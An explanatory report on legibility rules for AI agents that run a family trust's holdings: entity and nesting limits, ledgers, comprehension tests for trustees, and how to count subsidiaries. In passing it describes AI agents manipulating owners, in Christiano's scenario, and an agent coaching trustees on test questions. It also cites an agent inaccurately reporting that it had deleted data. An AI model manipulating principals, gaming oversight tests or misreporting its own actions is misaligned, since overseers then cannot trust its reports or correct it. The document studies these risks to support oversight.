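# Legibility requirements for what AI agents own and control: keeping holdings understandable to the people they serve

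## What a legibility requirement is and what problem it answers

A legibility requirement is a rule for an artificial intelligence (AI) system that manages money or runs a business on someone's behalf. It lets the system set up only companies, accounts and contracts that the person can understand. Most of its parts come from company law, bookkeeping and fund management, where owners have always needed some control over what their managers do with their property. AI increases the scale of the problem because software can form companies and sign contracts far faster than an owner can read about them.

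A legibility requirement addresses a problem that can arise even when an AI system does what its owner asked. Someone who tells a system to make money over ten years may well get the money, but may also end up with companies, debts and promises so tangled that neither they nor their lawyers can work out what they own or how to get out of it.

### Principals, agents and holdings

Economists and lawyers call someone who acts for another person or organization an agent, and the one they act for the principal. For example, a letting agency that finds tenants for a landlord is the landlord's agent. Here, the agent is an AI system that acts for its principal over a long period with little supervision. Its holdings are everything it owns, controls or owes on the principal's behalf, including property, debts and unfinished contracts. Debts count because a principal who sees only the assets may think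 an insolvent business is rich.

An entity is a company, trust, partnership or similar body that can own property and owe debts in its own name. The definition in the Ohio Revised Code (2021) includes general partnerships, limited liability companies, business trusts, cooperative associations and "any similar organization that has a governing statute". If a rule limited only "companies", an agent could still use many of the other forms. A subsidiary is an entity that another entity owns or controls, and it can have subsidiaries of its own.

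People commonly create entities for limited liability, which means that a company's owners can ordinarily lose only what they put into it. If a subsidiary fails with $200,000 in assets and $1 million in debts, its creditors share the $200,000 and cannot claim the owner's savings or other companies. A careful manager with ten risky ventures therefore has a good reason to put each one in its own entity. The limited liability company (LLC), a common form for small American businesses, gives its owners this protection.

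### The four parts, and a family trust

Suppose a family trust, whose trustees look after property for the family's benefit, gives an agent $10 million and tells it to grow the money over ten years. The trust is the principal, and the trustees speak for it. They set no limits on how the agent structures the holdings. Two years later, without disobeying any instructions, the agent runs 140 entities in nine jurisdictions, stacked six layers deep, with 2,300 open contracts. Reading every contract at half an hour each would take a trustee 1,150 hours, or about 29 weeks of full-time work. Meanwhile, the agent would add about three contracts a day if it kept up its average pace from the first two years.

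The trustees now propose a rule, with one term for each part of a legibility requirement.

| Part | What it governs | After two years without a rule | The trust's proposed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity limit | The largest number of entities the agent may have in existence at once | 140 | 12 |
| Nesting depth | The number of ownership layers between the principal and the lowest entity | 6 | 2 |
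| Standardized ledger | A complete record of assets, debts and transactions in one fixed format that outsiders can check | No requirement | Required |
| Unwinding on demand | Closing a position and returning its value to the principal within a set time and at a set maximum cost | No requirement | 90% of value convertible to cash within 30 days |

A company that the trust owns directly sits at the first layer and that company's subsidiary at the second, where the proposed rule stops.

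Each part prevents a problem that the others would allow. Twelve entities in a single chain would stay within the entity limit but still put eleven companies between the trust and the one at the bottom. The books of 140 entities could be accurate to the cent but too long for anyone to read. A principal can thoroughly understand a position, such as a fifteen-year lease with no break clause, and still have no way to leave it.

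The trustees' draft has gaps too. It limits the time for turning holdings into cash but not the cost of doing so, so the agent might try to comply by holding assets it could sell within a month only at a ruinous discount. It also doesn't limit contracts, although an agent can direct a business through agreements without owning any of it.

### How an obedient agent gets there

The problem starts with the instruction. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes agents that take a general goal, then form and carry out complex plans on their own. Its example, borrowed from the technology executive Mustafa Suleyman, is an instruction to make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months from a $100,000 investment. The paper compares the difficulty of specifying an AI system's goal to what economists call an incomplete contract, one that cannot cover everything that will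 turn out to matter. The trust's instruction is even more open. It specifies a quantity to increase and a date, but not whether the trustees should be able to understand the result, so an agent that considers only what the instruction includes will ignore whether they can.

The agent then makes a series of useful additions, each of which a competent lawyer might have recommended. It buys a rental building and puts it in a separate LLC, so that a tenant's lawsuit cannot reach the rest of the money. It does the same with the next building. A lender wants its collateral in a company with no other debts. A partner in a joint venture wants a shared company, and a property abroad is easier to hold through a local one. Later the agent adds another layer, a holding company above several of these companies, so that it can sell them together.

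When people did this work, fees, forms and waiting slowed it down, but these obstacles are shrinking. In *Why Every AI Agent Should Have Its Own LLC*, Crawford (2026) argued for one company per agent and called the arrangement "operationally insane until forming an entity took fifteen minutes". This is a sales pitch, written on behalf of Meow, a business-banking service that sells the fifteen-minute formation. If the figure is right, the trust's 140 entities would take about 35 hours to form, spread over two years.

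No single step looks wrong, partly because each new entity looks as modest as the first to a trustee reading the memo that proposes it, even though it can add more relations to check than the one before. Any two entities may share a loan, a guarantee or a lease. Among *n* entities there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, or 66 pairs for 12 entities and 9,730 for 140. Most pairs in a tidy group will have nothing to do with each other, but somebody has to know which ones do. The 140th entity alone can add as many as 139 relations to check.

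At some point the trustees stop keeping track of the structure itself and rely on the agent's summaries of it. Returns are good, so they tell it to carry on. The agent still obeys their instructions, but those instructions become less specific as the holdings grow more complex.

No director of a large multinational could list its subsidiaries from memory either. But such a business usually has employees who know its separate parts, and the directors can question them one at a time and play them off against each other. The trustees can't do this, because a single agent holds all the information about the trust and they know only what it tells them.

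### What goes wrong for the trustees and for others

The trustees' own orders can cause the damage. Suppose they tell the agent to sell a shipping business, unaware that it guarantees a loan to some housing companies several layers down. The sale lets the lender demand its money back, and the housing companies fail. A good agent would warn the trustees first, but if they cannot check the warning, they can only take it on faith or ignore it.

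Other people may suffer before the trustees learn of a problem. A company at the sixth layer might neglect repairs in a block of flats because the trustees, who would never have allowed this, do not know they own the building. If the company cannot pay for the harm, limited liability leaves the tenants with the loss. La Nación reported that in June 2026 Argentina's president, Javier Milei, proposed a legal form for companies run by AI agents or robots, with human shareholders optional, and called limited liability indispensable to it. The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that the threat of prison, which deters human executives, is irrelevant to an AI. If he is right, oversight by an owner who can see what the company does is one of the few remaining checks.

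Even if the trustees found out and wanted to change course, they would be bound by existing contracts until those ended, and partners could veto changes. To close a company that owns other companies, they would first have to sell, move or close those, so much of the work would have to go layer by layer from the bottom. Dismissing the agent would not help much, because it would know the holdings best and a replacement would need months to learn how they fit together.

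Entities also continue to exist after people lose interest in them. The trustees gave the agent ten years to grow the money but set no end date for what it built to do so. A trustee retires, the grandchildren who succeed her have never seen the original instruction, and the agent keeps renewing leases and registrations because nobody has told it to stop. The tax returns and duties to tenants continue as well.

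### An early statement of the worry

The fear that owners might keep title to things while losing control of them is older than today's tools. In *What failure looks like*, a blog post on how AI might go badly, Paul Christiano (2019) contrasted goals that are easy to measure, such as increasing a person's wealth on paper, with goals that are hard to measure, such as increasing their effective control over resources. He argued that machine learning widens the gap because it can search enormous numbers of strategies for ones that raise the measured figure. He pictured investors who "own" shares in ever more profitable corporations and try to use the profits to affect the world, but end up surrounded by advisers who manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded. People would in fact get richer for a while. There might be no single point at which everybody agreed that things had gone wrong,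 and in the short term the loss of control would look much like corporate lobbying or the ordinary problems between owners and managers.

The trust's problem resembles the one Christiano described, in that people have wealth on paper without controlling it, and no single moment would raise an alarm. But his scenario involves manipulative advisers, because it assumes people have failed at intent alignment, the task of building AI systems that try to do what their principals want. The trust's agent doesn't manipulate anyone. In the discussion under the post, Christiano added that his median expectation was for people to solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. If that future is more likely, obedient agents with confused owners deserve at least as much attention as manipulative agents, and the post covers them only by implication.

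Carl Shulman, a commenter there, thought halfway states of this kind were unstable because people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to make better-aligned AI and undo most of the damage. By the same reasoning, the trustees could order their agent to simplify the trust's holdings. But they would first have to notice the need, and the other parties to the 2,300 contracts would have no duty to release the trust just because its trustees were confused.

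Since 2019, researchers have done some economic analysis of this worry, and a good deal of practical infrastructure for AI-run companies has developed. Hadfield and Koh tie the worry to incomplete contracts, and add that even when an agent is clearly optimizing, people cannot be sure what it is optimizing. Firms such as Meow now sell company formation through AI agents. Governments are considering legal forms for AI-run companies, including Delaware's proposed Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), which Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) presented in July. According to Stan's *Delaware AIC* (2026), the AIC would let an AI agent own property and sign contracts inside a supervised trial scheme.

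Christiano also expected ad hoc restrictions to work for a time, then fail once the system became too complex for people to police by their own reasoning. A legibility requirement is such a restriction, but it limits the complexity itself. That is a reason to adopt it early, while the trustees can still tell whether the agent is complying.

### The Manfred case

ClawBank, which sells legal and financial services for AI agents, announced on 1 May 2026 that its agent Manfred had formed its own company. According to BlockEden.xyz's *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026), a blog post from a blockchain infrastructure vendor, the agent filled in a form from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS, the US tax authority), received an Employer Identification Number (EIN, a business's tax number), opened a federally insured bank account and set up a cryptocurrency wallet. It planned to begin trading by the end of the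 month. ClawBank's founder, Justice Conder, told the news site CoinDesk that to the company's knowledge no AI agent had done this before. Gadget Review's *AI Agent Files Its Own Company Papers and Opened a Crypto Wallet* reports this only as a claim.

This remains a claim. A state filing would be the natural proof, but neither BlockEden.xyz nor the news site Unchained, which restated CoinDesk's report, reproduces one or names the state of registration. Conder works from Kent, Ohio, but Manfred's company may be registered elsewhere, since ClawBank can form LLCs in any US state, according to *An AI Just Got a Bank Account* on Rentier Digital, a personal blog. The company's legal form is also unclear, because Conder spoke of a corporation while both blogs describe an LLC.

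Conder called the result a "zero-human company", which is the weakest part of the story. BlockEden.xyz wrote that no human signed the founding documents, but also argued that the tax form requires a "responsible party" who is a natural person and that banks must identify the people who own a business account. Meow's *Business Banking Account for an LLC* describes a comparable service in which the owner's identity check is the only step that needs a human. So a person was very probably formally responsible for Manfred. Rentier Digital names Conder as the legal guarantor, meaning someone who promises to pay if the company does not. The blog shows no document to support this, and no other account of the case confirms it.

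Rentier Digital also appears to overstate what a guaranty would do. It says Conder would be liable for the company's torts (civil wrongs such as negligence) as well as its broken contracts. But the Ohio State University Farm Office explains that a personal guaranty leaves an LLC's other protections in place, including the one against liability for the business's torts. Weltman, a law firm, adds that a guaranty must be in writing and binds the guarantor only to its precise words. So if Ohio law applies and Conder's guaranty exists, a person injured by the carelessness of Manfred's company might still get nothing from it.

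An outsider cannot tell from these reports where Manfred's company is registered, what form it takes or who answers for it. That is some reason to want a ledger that people other than the operator can check. The reports don't show that nobody understands the holdings, since the case involves only one company and Conder presumably knows whose name is on the bank account.

In June ClawBank and a partner firm, Shodai, announced that two ClawBank agents had negotiated and signed a contract with each other. According to the companies' account, which Unchained reported, Conder had given the agents one goal: to find another legal entity and buy or sell something. They agreed on the sale of a logo, with a single milestone. The goal was loose, but one sale completed it. The trust agent's goal, "grow the money", is never complete, because the agent can always find one more company worth forming.

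### Three rules that do a different job

A wealth cap limits how much an agent may hold, while a legibility requirement limits the form its holdings may take. The trust's agent could turn $10 million into $500 million inside twelve entities and still meet the legibility requirement. Under a $10 million cap, it could still spread the money over 140 entities, at about $71,000 each. The legibility requirement may well lower returns, because it rules out some profitable structures, and a trust that accepts it may lose ground to rivals that do not. A drafter has to weigh these drawbacks, but they are not the purpose of the rule.

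A legibility requirement differs from approval of each action, in which a human consents before every purchase or contract. At three contracts a day, the trustees would soon consent out of habit. They would also be reviewing single steps, when the problem is visible only in the total. Had they approved all 140 formations one by one, they would now own the same 140 entities. The legibility requirement applies to the total. The agent may trade within its twelve entities without asking anyone, but it may not form a thirteenth, however good the reason. A principal can use both rules, and probably should also require approval for a handful of very large decisions.

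The requirement also doesn't depend on understanding how the AI model computes its choices. Hadfield and Koh call the workings of neural networks "still largely mysterious", but the trustees need not wait for that to change. They can look up who owns the building and when the loan falls due in registers, bank records and contracts. Even a perfect account of the model's computation would not give them a list of their debts. However, they cannot learn the agent's motives from financial records. An agent with bad aims could keep twelve well-ordered companies and accurate books for years, and the trustees' protection would then depend on seeing what it had done with the money and getting most of it back within 30 days.

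## Deciding what the principal must be able to understand

If the trustees of the family trust wrote into their rule that the agent must keep its holdings understandable, the requirement would mean little unless they also specified who must understand the holdings, which questions that person must be able to answer, what help they may use and how long they may take. A tax lawyer with a month and the full files might follow all 140 entities, while a retired teacher with twenty minutes and a two-page summary might get lost among the twelve that the proposed rule allows.

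A comprehension test puts these choices in writing as a set of questions about the holdings, which the principal must answer correctly for the holdings to meet the legibility requirement. An agent could obey every limit on entities and layers and still build something that the trustees cannot follow, and they would find this out by taking the test.

### Whose understanding counts

With an individual owner, the same person takes the test, gives the orders and bears the losses. But understanding the holdings then depends on her memory alone, so if she falls ill, there may be no one who understands them.

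A board can know more than any of its members, which makes it harder to define what counts as passing. Suppose five directors can each answer 80% of the questions, and each director's gaps are independent of the others'. For 99.97% of the questions, at least one director will know the answer. A majority will know it for 94%, and all five will know it for only 33%. A rule that "the board" must understand the holdings could mean any of these. The first two figures depend on the directors having different gaps. If they all learned about the holdings from the same summary by the agent, they probably share its omissions, and the board knows little more than one director.

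A professional trustee, whom a family pays to look after its property, could pass a harder test, and courts have some idea of what to expect from one. Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, describe how licensing exams, malpractice cases, professional codes, peer review and insurance prices together create a standard of competent conduct, and argue that AI agents have no equivalent. But the family would then rely on one agent, the trustee, to understand another. If no family member could pass the test, the family would have trouble telling whether the trustee was doing the job.

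For the family trust, a sensible choice is to separately test each person who can give the agent orders, and require at least two to pass. If one of them resigned, the trust would still have someone who had passed. A hired professional could also take the test, but should take it in place of the trustees only if the family has also given that professional the power to give orders.

### Why disclosure is not enough

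Making the agent disclose everything may not remove the need to test whether people understand what it discloses. Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman (2014), in *Disclosure*, a review of research on the psychology of disclosure rules, report that people have limited attention, direct it toward what they would like to hear, and misjudge probabilities. These tendencies can weaken or even reverse a disclosure's intended effect. Simpler, standardized and more vivid disclosures can work better.

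The amount of reading is another obstacle. *TMI?*, Bubb's review of Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider's book *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), retells their story of a person who reads every disclosure they encounter in a day, starting with the fine print in a television commercial and the label on the toaster. The trustees had 1,150 hours of contracts to read before they proposed any rule.

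Loewenstein and colleagues also found that disclosure often changes the discloser's behavior more than the reader's. A restaurant that must post its hygiene grade may clean the kitchen even if few diners look at the grade. A comprehension test could have a similar effect on an agent. If a failed test stops the agent from forming entities or signing long contracts, an agent seeking to grow has a reason to keep its holdings easy to follow. It also has a reason to coach the trustees on the likely questions, so it should not see the questions in advance.

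### A test for the family trust

The test below covers five subjects. For each, a trustee could answer the question in the middle column by finding the relevant line in a report, but to answer the question on the right, she would have to work out what would happen next.

| Subject | Recall question | Prediction question |
|---|---|---|
| What do we own? | Which company owns the warehouse? | If we sold the holding company tomorrow, which buildings would go with it? |
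| Whom do we owe? | How much do we owe the bank, and when is it due? | If interest rates rose by two points, which company would run short of cash first? |
| Who controls each part? | Who can sign for the shipping business? | If our joint-venture partner opposed a sale, what could we still do without them? |
| What happens if one part fails? | Which companies guarantee another company's debts? | If the shipping business stopped paying its lenders, who else would have to pay, and how much? |
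| How do we get out? | How much notice does the longest lease require? | If we needed 90% of our money in 30 days, what would we sell first, and at what loss? |

Someone other than the agent must write the answer key. American law obliges a human agent to tell the principal any facts the principal would want to know, but Cheong and colleagues argue that AI agents cannot reliably do so, because they lack dependable access to their own state. In one case they describe, an agent told a researcher that it had deleted certain names from its memory. It had removed them from a stored file, but they were still in the text of its current session. An accountant who doesn't depend on the agent should build the key from company registers, bank statements and signed contracts.

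The answer key for a prediction question is partly a guess, and two good accountants may disagree about how much a quick sale would lose. The examiner can accept a range of answers and occasionally check that range by closing a small position to see how long it takes and what it costs.

### What people understand of an agent's work

A recent study suggests that a test using only recall questions would pass too many people. In *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 20 regular users of AI agents reviewed finished office tasks, such as screening CVs or sorting customer reviews, over 46 sessions. In half the sessions, participants had only the chat window, which showed the agent's progress and result. They could name 78% of the agent's main steps, but correctly answered only 57% of questions about how it had carried out the task, and correctly judged whether the task had succeeded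 in just 7 of 23 sessions. In the other half, they also had a graph of the agent's steps. They then named 94% of the main steps, answered 82% of the questions correctly and judged success correctly in 15 of 23 sessions.

Every task in those sessions contained an error, so the study measured how often people miss mistakes but not how often they raise false alarms. A participant who distrusted everything would have scored perfectly. Still, a trustee who can list the agent's steps but misses two-thirds of its failures does not understand much of what it did.

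The graph helped most when the error lay in the structure of the work. In one task the prompt had swapped the destinations of two groups of articles, and the graph raised the share of participants who noticed from one in six to five in six. In another the agent had accepted a fictional place in a CV as European, and the graph raised the score only from two in six to three in six. A chart of the trust's companies would probably help in the same uneven way. It could show the trustees that one company guarantees another's loan, but not that the agent had overvalued a building.

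They would have to compare the chart with something else to do that. In the study by Wu and colleagues, participants judged correctly in 17 of 23 sessions when they cross-checked several kinds of evidence, but in only 1 of 10 when they looked only at the output. Participants chose how to check, so those who cross-checked may have been better at the task anyway.

Better presentation can also make people surer of wrong answers. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies, each with twelve employees of a large technology firm. In the third, participants had about five minutes to decide whether an agent had answered a question correctly, and half of the answers were wrong. They were right 73% of the time with an ordinary record of the agent's actions, and 77% with an improved display that listed the task's requirements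 and the agent's assumptions. With so few people, that difference could easily be chance. But when participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence on a seven-point scale was 3.6 with the ordinary record and 4.8 with the improved display. In an earlier study, participants who had accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable.

Neither experiment tested investors or directors, and a task that an agent finishes in minutes is much simpler than a group of companies. Still, interviews with software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) similarly found that people who reviewed an agent's actions could not necessarily anticipate or verify them. This finding is the best argument for prediction questions, because a trustee gives orders about the future.

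These findings affect what help the trustees should have during the test. They should be able to use notes, the ledger, the contracts and an ownership chart, because nobody can hold twelve companies in mind at once and the test is not meant to measure memory. They should not be able to ask the agent for the answers, and explanations written by another AI raise separate problems.

The trustees should also take the test more than once. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) summarizes earlier research in which software engineers paid less attention as a task went on, and developers spot-checked an agent's work instead of reviewing all of it. The trustees would have to stay attentive for ten years. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) adds that people who review only the finished work have to reconstruct the agent's logic from its results, while those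 present during the work understand the task differently. Asking the trustees a few questions whenever the agent forms a company would probably teach them more than a long annual exam would.

### How many questions to ask

A trustee who answers thirty out of thirty questions correctly may still be wrong about nearly one question in ten. If her true error rate were 10%, her chance of answering all thirty correctly would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. That is low, but not low enough to rule out a 10% error rate with much confidence.

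The usual 95% limit is the error rate *p* at which a perfect score would happen only 5% of the time. For thirty questions, (1 − *p*)³⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 9.5%. A statistical shortcut called the rule of three divides 3 by the number of questions, which gives 10%. The limit is the highest error rate consistent with her score at 95% confidence, and her real rate may well be much lower. If every error rate seemed equally likely before the test, the chance that she would get the next question right is 31/32, or about 97%.

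A drafter can work backward from the error rate that the trust can tolerate.

| Highest error rate to allow, at 95% confidence | Questions needed with no mistakes | Questions needed with one mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

Requiring a perfect score would fail many good trustees. Someone with a true error rate of 2% has only a 30% chance of answering 59 questions correctly. If the examiner asks 93 questions and allows one mistake, that chance rises to 44%, but the test is much longer. Resits, on the other hand, make it easier for weaker trustees to pass. A trustee with a 10% error rate who can try four fresh sets of thirty questions has a 16% chance of a perfect score on at least one, so the rule should limit resits or count all the attempts together.

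The calculation also assumes that the examiner draws questions at random and that each tests something separate. An examiner who asks thirty questions about one rental building learns little about whether the trustee understands the shipping business. Yes-or-no questions are a poor choice because a trustee who knows nothing will get about half of them right by guessing. An error rate also counts all errors equally, although confusing two addresses is harmless and forgetting a guarantee could ruin the trust. Random questions may miss the guarantee, so the examiner should ask about every large debt and guarantee, and sample only the rest.

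If the structure is small, the examiner may not need to ask only a sample of questions and estimate how the trustee would do on the rest. Twelve entities with five prediction questions each make 60 questions, which would take six hours at six minutes a question. The examiner could ask all of them over a couple of days. For 140 entities, the same exercise would take 700 questions and 70 hours.

### Scott's case against legibility

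A test that rewards simple holdings may also push the agent to discard useful things that are hard to explain. The political scientist James C. Scott argued in *Seeing Like a State* (1998) that officials who want to tax or manage a society first simplify it so that they can see it from a distance, and destroy valuable local knowledge in doing so.

Scott's main example is forestry in eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony. Officials reduced the forest to one number, its yearly yield of timber, and ignored the fodder, fruit, medicines and kindling that villagers took from it. Foresters then replanted it to suit this measure, with trees of one species and one age in straight rows. In *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010), an essay for the online magazine Cato Unbound, Scott wrote that this produced steady yields at low cost for nearly a century. But the uniform forest was more vulnerable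 to disease and storms, and growth declined steeply once it had used up the soil left by the old forest.

Scott used the Greek word *mētis* for the knowledge that comes only from practical experience. Every business depends on it, which is why workers can nearly halt production by following the written rules exactly. The trust's agent could do similar damage. Suppose a tenant pays a little less rent because he clears the snow and keeps an eye on the boiler. The arrangement works but is awkward to record and to ask about in a test, so the agent replaces it with a standard lease and a maintenance contract that costs more.

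An owner has more reason than an official to notice such losses. France taxed doors and windows because assessors could count them from outside. Peasants responded by building houses with as few as possible, and their health suffered for generations, but the officials did not bear that harm. The trustees would see at least part of the damage in their own returns. Scott extended his argument to large-scale capitalism, but granted that for capitalists "simplification must pay". This is only a partial safeguard, because the replanted forest was profitable for most of a century, and a tenant's loss of a good arrangement does not appear in the trust's accounts.

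The trustees also have much less power than a state, and tenants and partners can usually refuse the trust's terms. Scott thought the worst disasters needed four things together: simplification, an overconfident faith in scientific planning, a state willing to impose its plans by force, and a society too weak to resist. He called simplification by itself an unremarkable tool of modern government. A rule that applies from the start also has less local knowledge to destroy than one that makes an agent merge 140 working companies into twelve.

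Part of Scott's argument supports the requirement. He observed that an outsider who cannot make sense of a community has to rely on a "local tracker", who may manipulate him, and the trustees rely on their agent in the same way. The economist Brad DeLong, replying to Scott in *Perhaps. And Sometimes* (2010), gave the example of the emperor Justinian, who in 542 tried to stop great landowners from hiring away his soldiers as private enforcers. One of these landowners, Flavius Apion, had headed Justinian's bureaucracy. DeLong argued that a state that cannot see its society cannot curb local notables, but added that states have had trouble restraining their own officials whether or not they could see their societies. Trustees will therefore need the power to stop their agent as well as an understanding of what it has built.

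The best answer to Scott is probably to keep the test narrow. Jacob Levy, in a letter to Cato Unbound (2010), noted that Scott's planners often learned much of what they needed for their administrative purposes. The trustees need to know what they own, what they owe and how to leave, but not who clears the snow. A test that leaves out such details gives the agent no reason to standardize them.

### Fitting the limits to the person

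Any single standard will suit some principals badly. If a law limited every agent to the number of entities that the least able owner could follow, a professional trustee who could follow forty would give up returns to protect someone else. A limit based on what the trustee could follow would leave a retired teacher owning companies she could not follow.

A drafter can reduce this problem by letting the limits vary with tested ability. The trust's agent might start with four entities, then move to eight and later twelve as the trustees pass tests on the ones they already have. The increases should depend on test results because people are poor judges of their own understanding. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, participants who had only the chat window rated their understanding at 3.9 out of 5 on average, but they misjudged the outcome in most sessions.

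The trustees' ability can also fall. If trustees who passed the test with twelve entities retire and their successors can pass with only four, the trust has eight entities too many, and closing them will take time and money. Before raising the limit, the examiner should also test at least one likely successor. The law may also need a maximum that applies however well the trustees score, because the people who live in the trust's buildings or lend to its companies had no say in how complicated its owners let it become.

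## Limiting the number of entities

The agent can check an entity limit before it forms a company, whereas the trustees can fail a comprehension test only after the agent has built something they can't follow. The family trust's draft sets the limit at twelve but doesn't define what the agent has to count.

### What to count

Two careful counts of the same company's subsidiaries can differ by thousands. In *The Corporate Complexity of Global Systemically Important Banks*, Carmassi and Herring (2016) counted 1,246 subsidiaries at JPMorgan Chase at the end of 2013, but the US Federal Reserve's database listed 4,059 in June of that year. They counted a company only if the bank held a majority at every link in the chain of ownership. The Federal Reserve used a threshold of 25% and added some entities that the bank did not necessarily control.

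If only majority-owned companies counted toward the limit, the trust's agent could own 49% of a hundred companies without using any of its twelve places. A 25% threshold is safer, but a count based only on ownership can still miss large risks. Carmassi and Herring describe a bank that moved billions of dollars of troubled mortgage securities into a new Cayman Islands company. Outside investors put in 3.5% of the money, which the bank guaranteed against loss, and the bank lent the other 96.5%. The bank bore nearly all the company's risk, but the company was designed not to count as its subsidiary.

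The trust should count an entity if the trust owns at least 25% of it, if the agent can appoint or direct its managers, or if the trust has agreed to cover its losses. Control by contract needs a separate rule.

| Item | Does it use a place? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Dormant company | Yes, until it is dissolved | It may still owe money or guarantee a loan, and the agent can revive it |
| Trust or partnership | Yes | It can keep property and debts apart from the rest of the holdings |
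| Series of an LLC | Yes, one place per series | Each series can have its own assets and debts |
| On-chain organization | Yes, if the agent can direct it or the trust may have to pay its debts | It may appear in no company register |
| Crypto wallet | Usually not, but the agent must list it under its owner | It gives access to assets but cannot owe money |
| Foreign branch | No, but the agent must list it | It is part of the company that opened it |

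A series LLC, which some US states allow, is one company divided into compartments. If the whole company counted as one entity toward the limit, the agent could put a hundred businesses into a hundred compartments. An on-chain organization is a group that uses programs on a blockchain to pool money and vote on how to use it.

Crypto wallets are more like bank accounts. An agent can create thousands of them at almost no cost, so counting each one toward the limit would make the limit useless. But a wallet that needs an outsider's signature as well as the agent's is closer to a partnership, and should count toward the limit.

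### When to count, and for which agents

Carmassi and Herring took their figures from one month in each year, which works for research but not for a rule. An agent that can form a company in fifteen minutes, as Meow advertises, could run forty companies all summer and close 28 of them before a December count. The limit should therefore apply at all times. A company should count toward it from the moment the agent signs the papers to form or buy it until the register shows its dissolution and an accountant has found no remaining debts.

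If the rule only limits an agent to twelve companies at a time, the agent could replace all twelve every month and form 144 in a year, and the trustees would never catch up. The rule should also limit how many new entities the agent can form, perhaps to four a year.

A single purchase can push the number of entities over the limit. By the Federal Reserve's count, JPMorgan Chase went from 1,569 subsidiaries at the end of 2003 to 3,406 a year later, after it merged with Bank One. Carmassi and Herring explain that buyers often leave an acquired group's structure alone because reorganizing it costs money and takes up managers' time. The trust's agent should be allowed to buy a business only if the limit has room for every subsidiary that comes with it, or if the seller removes the extra ones before the sale.

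The limit must also apply to the combined holdings of all the agents that serve the same principal. If the trust hired five agents and gave each a limit of 12 entities, it could own 60. Each agent would have 66 pairs of its own entities to watch, 330 in total. The other 1,440 of the 1,770 possible pairs would join entities run by different agents. For example, one agent might borrow against a warehouse whose only tenant is a failing shop run by another agent. Both agents could report accurately, yet neither would mention the danger.

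The agents should share one list and reserve a place on it before forming an entity. Otherwise, two agents could both see eleven entities and each form a twelfth. The list should include entities set up by human managers, by the trustees themselves and by any agent that the trust's agents hire, because the trustees have to understand those too. It should also cover other trusts that the same people control, or the family could get twelve more places by creating a second trust. A shared limit conflicts with Crawford's advice to give every agent its own company, because a trust with thirty agents would then need thirty companies.

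### Why difficulty grows faster than the count

Each of *n* entities could deal with *n* − 1 others, and each pair involves two entities, so there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs. Going from twelve entities to 140 multiplies the number of entities by less than twelve but the number of pairs by about 147, from 66 to 9,730. One company can guarantee another's debts without getting a guarantee in return, so there are twice as many possible guarantees as pairs, 132 among twelve entities and 19,460 among 140.

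Real groups use only a small share of these possible links. Most subsidiaries have one main owner, and a company that rents out flats has no reason to trade with every other company in the group. If each entity dealt with three others, 12 entities would have 18 links and 140 would have 210, so the number of links would grow only in proportion to the number of entities. But a forgotten guarantee could still exist between any of the other 9,520 pairs in the larger group.

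*Missing the Wood for the Wrong Trees*, a paper on measuring the complexity of problems, argues that difficulty depends on how many variables or relations a person must consider at the same time, and that the total number is a misleading measure. People who control a system usually adjust one input after another. By this argument, a trustee who wants to sell the shipping business needs to understand only the links that affect the sale. The pair count is therefore best treated as an upper limit on what might need checking.

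An agent can also make a group easier to understand without closing any companies. If all loans inside the group had to go through one treasury company, twelve entities would have at most 11 lending relationships instead of 66. But every company would then depend on the treasury company staying solvent.

### How much a person can consider at once

The best-known estimate of how many variables people can consider together comes from *How many variables can humans process?* (Halford et al., 2005). Participants interpreted graphs of statistical interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on another. For example, a rise in interest rates may hurt a housing company only if its loan has a variable rate. *What Do Transitive Inference and Class Inclusion Have in Common?* describes the graphs as bar charts of invented data, in which participants had to notice how differences between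 bars changed from one condition to another. Participants could not easily break the problem into smaller parts.

In one study, participants' accuracy and speed fell significantly between three variables and four, and with five they did no better than chance. They were academics used to interpreting this kind of data, according to an announcement quoted in the blog post *You can handle four variables at a time* (2005), so most trustees would probably do no better. *The Magical Mystery Four*, an article in a psychology journal, similarly puts the capacity of young adults' working memory at three to five meaningful items.

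People who reach this limit may carry on instead of asking for help. When it announced Halford's results, the University of Queensland (2005) warned that an overloaded worker may simplify the task and make the wrong decision. But participants' confidence fell along with their performance, so a trustee who feels lost should take the feeling seriously.

Despite these results, the trust could own more than four companies, because trustees can use notes and group companies together. *Planning Following Stroke* explains the drawback of grouping with the example of speed, which is distance divided by time. A driver can read speed as a single number on a dial, but she can't tell from the dial alone how the speed would change if the journey took longer. Similarly, a trustee who thinks of five rental companies as "the housing business" can easily compare it with the shipping business, but may forget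 that one rental company guarantees another's loan.

Twelve entities are manageable if they fall into three or four groups and the links inside a group rarely affect decisions outside it. A drafter could add a rule that no routine decision may depend on more than three or four entities at once. Eight companies that all guarantee one another would fail this rule, while twelve mostly independent ones might pass.

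An ownership chart helps, but it gets harder to read as it grows. The designers of *Graph Mapping*, a reasoning test based on network diagrams, expected puzzles to be harder when they had more points and lines, and when a point had to be identified through its neighbors rather than by counting its own lines. The trustees face this second difficulty when they trace a debt through several companies. But the test's points are unlabelled and an ownership chart has names on it, so the trustees should time a few such searches on their own chart.

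### What happened to companies that grew more complicated

Investors can have trouble following a company that runs only two or three businesses. In *Complicated Firms*, Cohen and Lou (2011) used data from 1977 to 2009 to compare American companies of this kind with imitations built by combining single-industry companies in proportion to each company's sales. For example, the imitation of a company that gets 40% of its sales from chocolate, 30% from tacos and 30% from light bulbs would combine chocolate, taco and light bulb companies in those proportions. News about an industry should affect the price of a company and its imitation at the same time, but the imitation's price tended to move first.

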